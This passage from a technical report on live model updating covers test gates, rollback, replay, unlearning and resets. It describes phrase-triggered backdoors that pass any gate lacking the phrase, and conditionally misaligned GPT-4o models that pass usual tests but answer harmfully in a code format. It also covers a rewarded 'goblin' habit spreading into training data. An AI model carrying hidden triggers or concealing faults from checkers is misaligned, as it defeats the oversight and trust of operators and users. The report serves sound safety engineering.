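A test becomes less reliable each time an operator uses it to choose a model. Suppose 100 candidates are all equally good and would solve 70% of tasks in the long run. On one set of 500 tasks, the luckiest will probably score about 75%. An operator who picks that candidate will expect a five-point improvement that doesn't exist. *BRIDGE* (2026), which describes a gate for clinical models, deals with this by evaluating each candidate on data that was not used to select it. It also requires the lower end of the estimated range of improvement to exceed a minimum.

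*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a simple gate on small Qwen2.5 models, keeping any prompt edit that raised the score on the same 40 maths problems. In one experiment, where only one substantial improvement was available, 30 to 42% of the accepted edits did not improve accuracy on fresh problems. When no real improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

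The alternative gate uses the sequential test described in the section on monitoring, with the same multipliers and threshold of 20, but the score rises when only the candidate answers correctly. This must happen at least eight times before the gate accepts a candidate. The gate accepted the one real improvement in every run and almost nothing else. When the available improvement was smaller, the gate's strictness reduced the gain to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simple gate.

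As in monitoring, the 5% limit on mistakes applies to each candidate separately, so useless updates can still accumulate. *SGM* (2025) and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) therefore spread a single error budget over all updates. For example, update number *i* could receive 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) of a 5% budget, because these shares never total more than 1. The first update would then need at least ten straight wins, and the hundredth at least 31. ZayxShawn tried a different correction across updates and found it so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

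These guarantees are weaker if the developer keeps reusing the same test questions, because later candidate updates may be adapted to them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that the only known safe approach used to be a fresh test set whenever a choice depended on earlier results, and it offers a method for reusing a test set more safely. A live product receives plenty of new requests, but someone still has to determine the correct answers to them.

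### Harms the test set doesn't contain

A gate can't stop a harm that none of its tests would reveal. Souly and colleagues' backdoors were triggered only by a certain phrase, so a candidate with one would pass any number of tests that didn't contain the phrase. For that attack, β is close to 1, even if the gate catches 99% of ordinary faults.

When an update adds new information, such as a user's correction to a local clinic's opening hours, a fixed test can show that the update hasn't damaged the model's arithmetic or its refusals, but not that the new hours are right. A gate that requires improvement on independent questions would reject the correction, because none of those questions concern the clinic, while one that checks only for damage would accept it whether it was true or false. To check the hours, the operator needs another source, such as the clinic's website or a second user.

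### How much speed survives?

The delay depends mainly on what the gate runs. Settlement's language test needs only two loss calculations on a short passage. In its ALFWorld test, the current and updated agents each attempt 20 tasks. If each attempt takes two minutes, all 40 take two minutes on 40 machines or 80 minutes on one. Over a run of 274 real tasks, the gate added about 480 attempts.

Rejected updates also use resources. On its own text, Settlement's smallest model computed about 43 updates for each one it kept. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, points out that the operator has already trained the candidate and obtained the labelled data before the gate accepts or rejects it. The paper also tries testing the current model before training, so that the operator can skip an update that isn't needed.

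A well-adjusted gate can reject updates with little loss of learning. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) studies a model that learns private exceptions to a shared rule. A strict gate and a looser one both reduced false exceptions, but they lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 0.1 points respectively, compared with no gate. In tests where no exception existed, the model still proposed one 0.2% of the time with the strict gate and 4.3% with the looser one.

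A product like Composer can test each update before serving it and still keep most of its speed, because large batches already take hours to collect and one test covers feedback from thousands of people. Testing would cause much more delay in a system that changes its shared weights after every message. A few quick checks might fit between two messages, but a test for rare failures would not, and checking a new fact may take days.

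The system can save a correction as a note for the user who made it and apply it in that user's next answer, while the shared weight update waits for the gate. Other users benefit later, perhaps after five hours if the update joins a batch like Composer's.

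## Can a bad update be undone?

A gate will sometimes let a harmful update through, and the operator may not find out for days. Suppose false feedback in Composer's 100th update teaches it an insecure way to store passwords, and a customer reports the problem just after the 120th. At five hours per version, the fault has been in deployed versions for about 100 hours. The 20 later updates have also taught the model useful things that the engineers want to keep.

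| Method | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restore checkpoint 99 | Everything learned since then | All the useful learning from updates 100 to 120 |
| Discard an adapter | Everything that adapter learned | All of one customer's learning; works only if the harm is confined to that adapter |
| Reset some layers to checkpoint 99 | Whatever those layers learned since then | Part of the useful learning; harm in the other layers remains |
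| Retrain from checkpoint 99 without the false feedback | The direct effect of that feedback | The computing time for 21 updates |
| Train further on secure code | The bad habit, at least on similar requests | Little, but the habit may survive elsewhere |

Restoring a checkpoint is the quickest and most certain method, but it discards more learning the longer the fault goes unnoticed. If an ordinary update raises the model's score by 0.1 points and update 100 lowered it by three, then after 20 further updates the model is still one point worse than checkpoint 99, and restoring that checkpoint is an improvement. After 40 further updates, the model would be one point better than the checkpoint, and a rollback would lower the average score. The break-even point is 30 updates, or about six days. If the fault were a serious security hole, the engineers would roll back anyway, then retrain to recover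 the lost learning. They would also have to delete the false feedback, or the next update might reintroduce the fault.

The seemingly simpler method of subtracting update 100's weight change from the current weights can overcorrect, because later updates may have already offset part of that change. Suppose the toy model from the start of the report has a weight of 2 and gives the short answer 88% of the time, which is what users want. A bad update lowers the weight to 0, and later feedback brings it back to 1.5. Subtracting the bad update's change of −2 then raises the weight to 3.5 and the probability of a short answer to 97%, above the 88% that users want.

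### Why separate adapters limit the harm

If a company gives each of 500 customers a separate adapter on top of the same frozen model, a bad update to one adapter affects only that customer. Deleting the adapter returns the customer to the tested base model without affecting the other 499.

The customer needn't lose everything, because old copies of an adapter take little space to store. An adapter the size of Derehag's, with about 1.1 million weights, takes up roughly 2.2 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of copies at Composer's pace would fit in 4 gigabytes. The same number of checkpoints of a full model with 70 billion weights would take about 245 terabytes, so an operator might keep every checkpoint for a week and one a day after that.

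*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar safeguard for compressed models. Such a model rounds each weight to one of a few values, so all weights within a small range round to the same value. The method lets training move each weight only within its range and keeps the changes in a separate file. Removing the file restores the released model exactly. In the team's tests, the changes could hold 83 to 99% of a set of new facts, but the room for changes shrinks with each update. The team doesn't claim that safety tests of the released model also cover the updated one.

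### What an operator has to store

An operator can serve an old version again from a copy of its weights, but resuming training as if the bad update had never happened also requires the old optimizer state. For Adam, this state includes running averages based on recent gradients. If the operator restores the weights but keeps the current averages, gradients from the bad update will still affect the size of later steps. At the setting Marek and colleagues used for single sequences, this effect lasts for thousands of steps.

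The software around the model changes too. An agent restored to last month's version might call a tool that engineers have since renamed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends storing the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, the rules for routing requests, and any steps needed to convert saved memories. It also recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance.

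An operator who copied Derehag's faster arrangement would have to add durable checkpoints, or there would be nothing to restore.

### Training again without the bad examples

An operator can remove a few examples and keep the rest by returning to a checkpoint from before the first bad example and repeating the later training without them. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether such a replay can be exact. The original run recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the model's weights changed. The replay used the same software and type of processor, and replaced each deleted example with a blank given zero weight.

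For a model of 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate run of the same procedure in every weight and in the optimizer state. The two runs shared most of their code, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a bug in the shared code. In a smaller model, removing the examples and moving later ones up to fill the gaps gave different weights each time, because it changed which examples shared a batch, so several models can fit the description "the model trained without these examples."

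The log for the larger model took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The main cost is computing time. If *m* bad examples are scattered at random through the training, the operator must repeat on average about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

of it, even with a checkpoint just before the first one. One example means repeating half, and 20 mean repeating 95%. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples, the replay took 52 minutes and the original training had taken 53. Replay is cheap in the Composer example, where the false feedback sits in one recent update. It would be expensive for a customer who had given bad feedback all year.

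These experiments used fixed text. In a live system, users who give feedback after update 100 are reacting to a model that has already learned from the false feedback, so leaving out the original false feedback doesn't change their reactions.

### Removing one person's corrections

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this problem with two simulated robots. One carried an object through either of two gaps in a wall, and the other, an arm, placed an object on a shelf. Three scripted users with different preferences took turns correcting each robot over four sessions apiece. After every session, the robot trained on the new corrections, mixed with stored corrections from earlier sessions and some of its original demonstrations.

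The goal was to produce the robot that would exist if one user had never taken part. An operator with real users can't know what that robot would be like, but Pathak and Krishna could rerun the whole simulation without the user. They put the robot from the rerun and the robot produced by the undo method in the same situations and measured how differently they acted. They divided this difference by the difference that random variation in training produces, so the best score to expect from a method is about 1.

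When users corrected the delivery robot by taking over the controls, replaying the remaining sessions in order scored 0.91, while mixing the same corrections together and training on them once scored 1.30. Training order caused the difference, since replaying the sessions in shuffled order also moved the robot away from the goal. Later sessions influence the final robot more because it trains on them last. Order also mattered in the toy model, where identical corrections left it at 77% or 88% depending on their sequence.

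For the delivery robot, a control experiment ruled out the explanation that users' corrections depended on what others had taught it. Users corrected the original robot in every session, which removed that dependence, but training once on the mixed corrections still scored 1.30. For the arm, the same control reduced the error by about a quarter, so the dependence did matter there.

Replay failed when users only nudged the robot. The recorded correction was then a mixture of two actions:

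$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{user}}$$

With α at 0.3, 70% of each correction was the robot's own action, including habits it had learned from the removed user. Replay scored 1.50 for the delivery robot and 1.69 for the arm. Even replacing the recorded corrections with ones based on each user's true preference didn't solve the problem, because the removed user had also changed which situations the other users saw.

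The other methods did worse or left traces:

- Giving each user an adapter and deleting one cut the arm's success rate from 76% to 2%. The adapters had trained while the others were active and had come to depend on one another. Separate adapters protect users only if the operator trains and serves each one independently.
- Training on without a harmful user reduced one of that user's habits from 66 percentage points above the goal to 10, where it stayed. The user's old corrections were still in the stored data. Deleting them brought the habit down to about 1 point.

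When one of three users was obviously harmful, replay also identified that user in 85 to 95% of runs. When six users differed only in their tastes, replay ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did. The log also poses a privacy risk because it contains data from the person who asked to be removed, as does every checkpoint saved after that person's first session. The operator has to delete both after the replay.

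The study concerned robots and used small networks and perfectly consistent users, so it is only suggestive about text. A user who rewrites an email from scratch resembles someone taking over a robot's controls, while one who changes two words keeps most of the model's draft, along with anything other people taught the model about writing emails. If the comparison holds, lightly edited drafts would be the hardest feedback to clean.

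### Unlearning in language models

Most attempts to remove information from language models avoid replay because it takes a lot of compute. Researchers instead train the finished model to make the unwanted text less likely, a technique called unlearning. The result again depends on the order of the earlier training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, but varied when one of them, a set of refusals, came in the order. They then applied identical unlearning to the refusals.

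Yu and colleagues found that recent lessons were nearly always the slowest to unlearn, which is a problem for a live system because its operator will usually want to remove something the model has just learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, one common unlearning method lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In some models, the effect on maths scores also varied by more than 20 points depending on the order of learning. For a simplified linear model, they proved that a method using only the unwanted examples can't make models with different histories both match the retrained one.

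Later updates can also bring the information back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn the names of fictional authors, then trained it on harmless questions. Questions phrased like the unlearned ones restored the names more readily, even when they were about other authors, than differently phrased questions about the original authors. Paraphrasing the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it largely prevented this. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several other studies in which unlearned knowledge came back. An operator who unlearns a customer's address would therefore have to check for it again after later updates.

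### Resets without a diagnosis

An operator can also limit the damage from undetected faults by resetting the weights to a trusted version at regular intervals. Luo and colleagues tested this on their smallest model, the one that trained on its own text. Resetting it every eight chunks removed 94.2% of the damage, while resetting every 32 chunks removed only 36.1%. On human text, where updates were useful, resetting every eight chunks kept only 44.1% of the benefit.

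A company that returned to its last fully tested version every Monday would limit any hidden fault to a week. Its customers would lose a week of improvements each time, unless the company tested them and added them to the trusted version. Resetting the weights also leaves bad text in the model's context, and Luo and colleagues found that such text is harmful in itself.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tried to preserve more of what a model has learned by resetting it only when necessary. They worked with image classifiers that keep learning from their own predictions as the types of distortion in the images change. A classifier about to collapse assigns nearly everything to a few categories. When predictions become more concentrated than the recent average, their method resets the layers nearest the output, where they expect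 corruption to begin. The more concentrated the predictions are relative to that average, the more layers it resets. It also pulls important weights back towards values that worked earlier.

On the hardest test, accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with full resets at fixed intervals and 22.2% with the new method. The timing and extent of the resets both mattered. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 21.4% with the complete method, 17.2% with a fixed schedule and 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network.

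A similar warning might appear if a language model started repeating itself, but not if it learned a wrong drug dose, because its answers would be as varied as before. The same choice of layers may not work for language models either, since a false fact is not necessarily stored near the output.

### What a rollback can't reverse

Restoring checkpoint 99 stops Composer from writing more insecure password code, but it doesn't repair the code that customers accepted during those 100 hours. The company would have to warn them, which it can do only if it recorded which version produced each answer. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't help someone who has already followed a model's bad advice and taken the wrong dose or sent an angry message.

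Agents also act on other systems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends "compensating transactions" for these actions, such as refunding a mistaken payment. Some actions have no such remedy, including deleting the only copy of a file or showing one customer's phone number to another. The paper advises operators to identify irreversible actions before enabling an update and to control those actions more strictly. For example, an agent could need a person's approval to delete files during the first week after an update.

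A model's text can also outlast the model by becoming training data, as happened with the goblin habit mentioned earlier. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit then spread to responses generated without that personality, and OpenAI found many goblins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

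OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid mentioning them. Restoring an older model wouldn't have cleaned the data. An operator therefore needs to trace both where a faulty version's training data came from and where its answers went.

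### When fast updates speed up a repair

The goblins also illustrate the best safety argument for live updating, which is that fixes can reach users quickly. OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025 and was still suppressing it with an instruction the following April. Much of that time went into finding the cause, and faster updates wouldn't have shortened that search. But once engineers know the cause, a company that updates every five hours can give users a repaired model the same day.

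This matters most when there is no good version to restore. If a new model introduced the fault, a batch developer can go back to the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But suppose someone discovers a jailbreak that works on every checkpoint the company has saved. With Tab's traffic and one bad answer in 10,000 requests, users would receive about 8,300 bad answers during a five-hour repair, and 1.8 million during a 45-day wait, the average time to the next quarterly release. A batch developer can narrow this gap with a filter or an emergency release, although a filter may not recognise every version of the attack.

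A small amount of further training can sometimes undo a bad update. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a model that had learned to write insecure code and then begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, a side effect called emergent misalignment. After training on about 200 good examples, the model no longer misbehaved in the tests.

Those tests may have missed part of the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still give harmful answers when a request resembled the code training, such as one asking for the answer as a Python string. A quick repair can therefore hide a fault from the people checking for it. In a related experiment that mixed the two kinds of data, GPT-4o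 trained on 90% insecure code gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when it had to use the code format.

Repairs can also cause new faults. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automatic system for improving small models. In one case, the system added 17 examples to fix two remaining errors, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. It then went back to the earlier version instead of adding more examples.

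Fast repair improves safety when the engineers know what went wrong, have correct examples to train on, and can test the new version on requests unlike those examples. For the jailbreak, they would try other wordings and languages, and check that the model still answers harmless questions on the same subject. If a clean checkpoint exists, they can serve it in the meantime.
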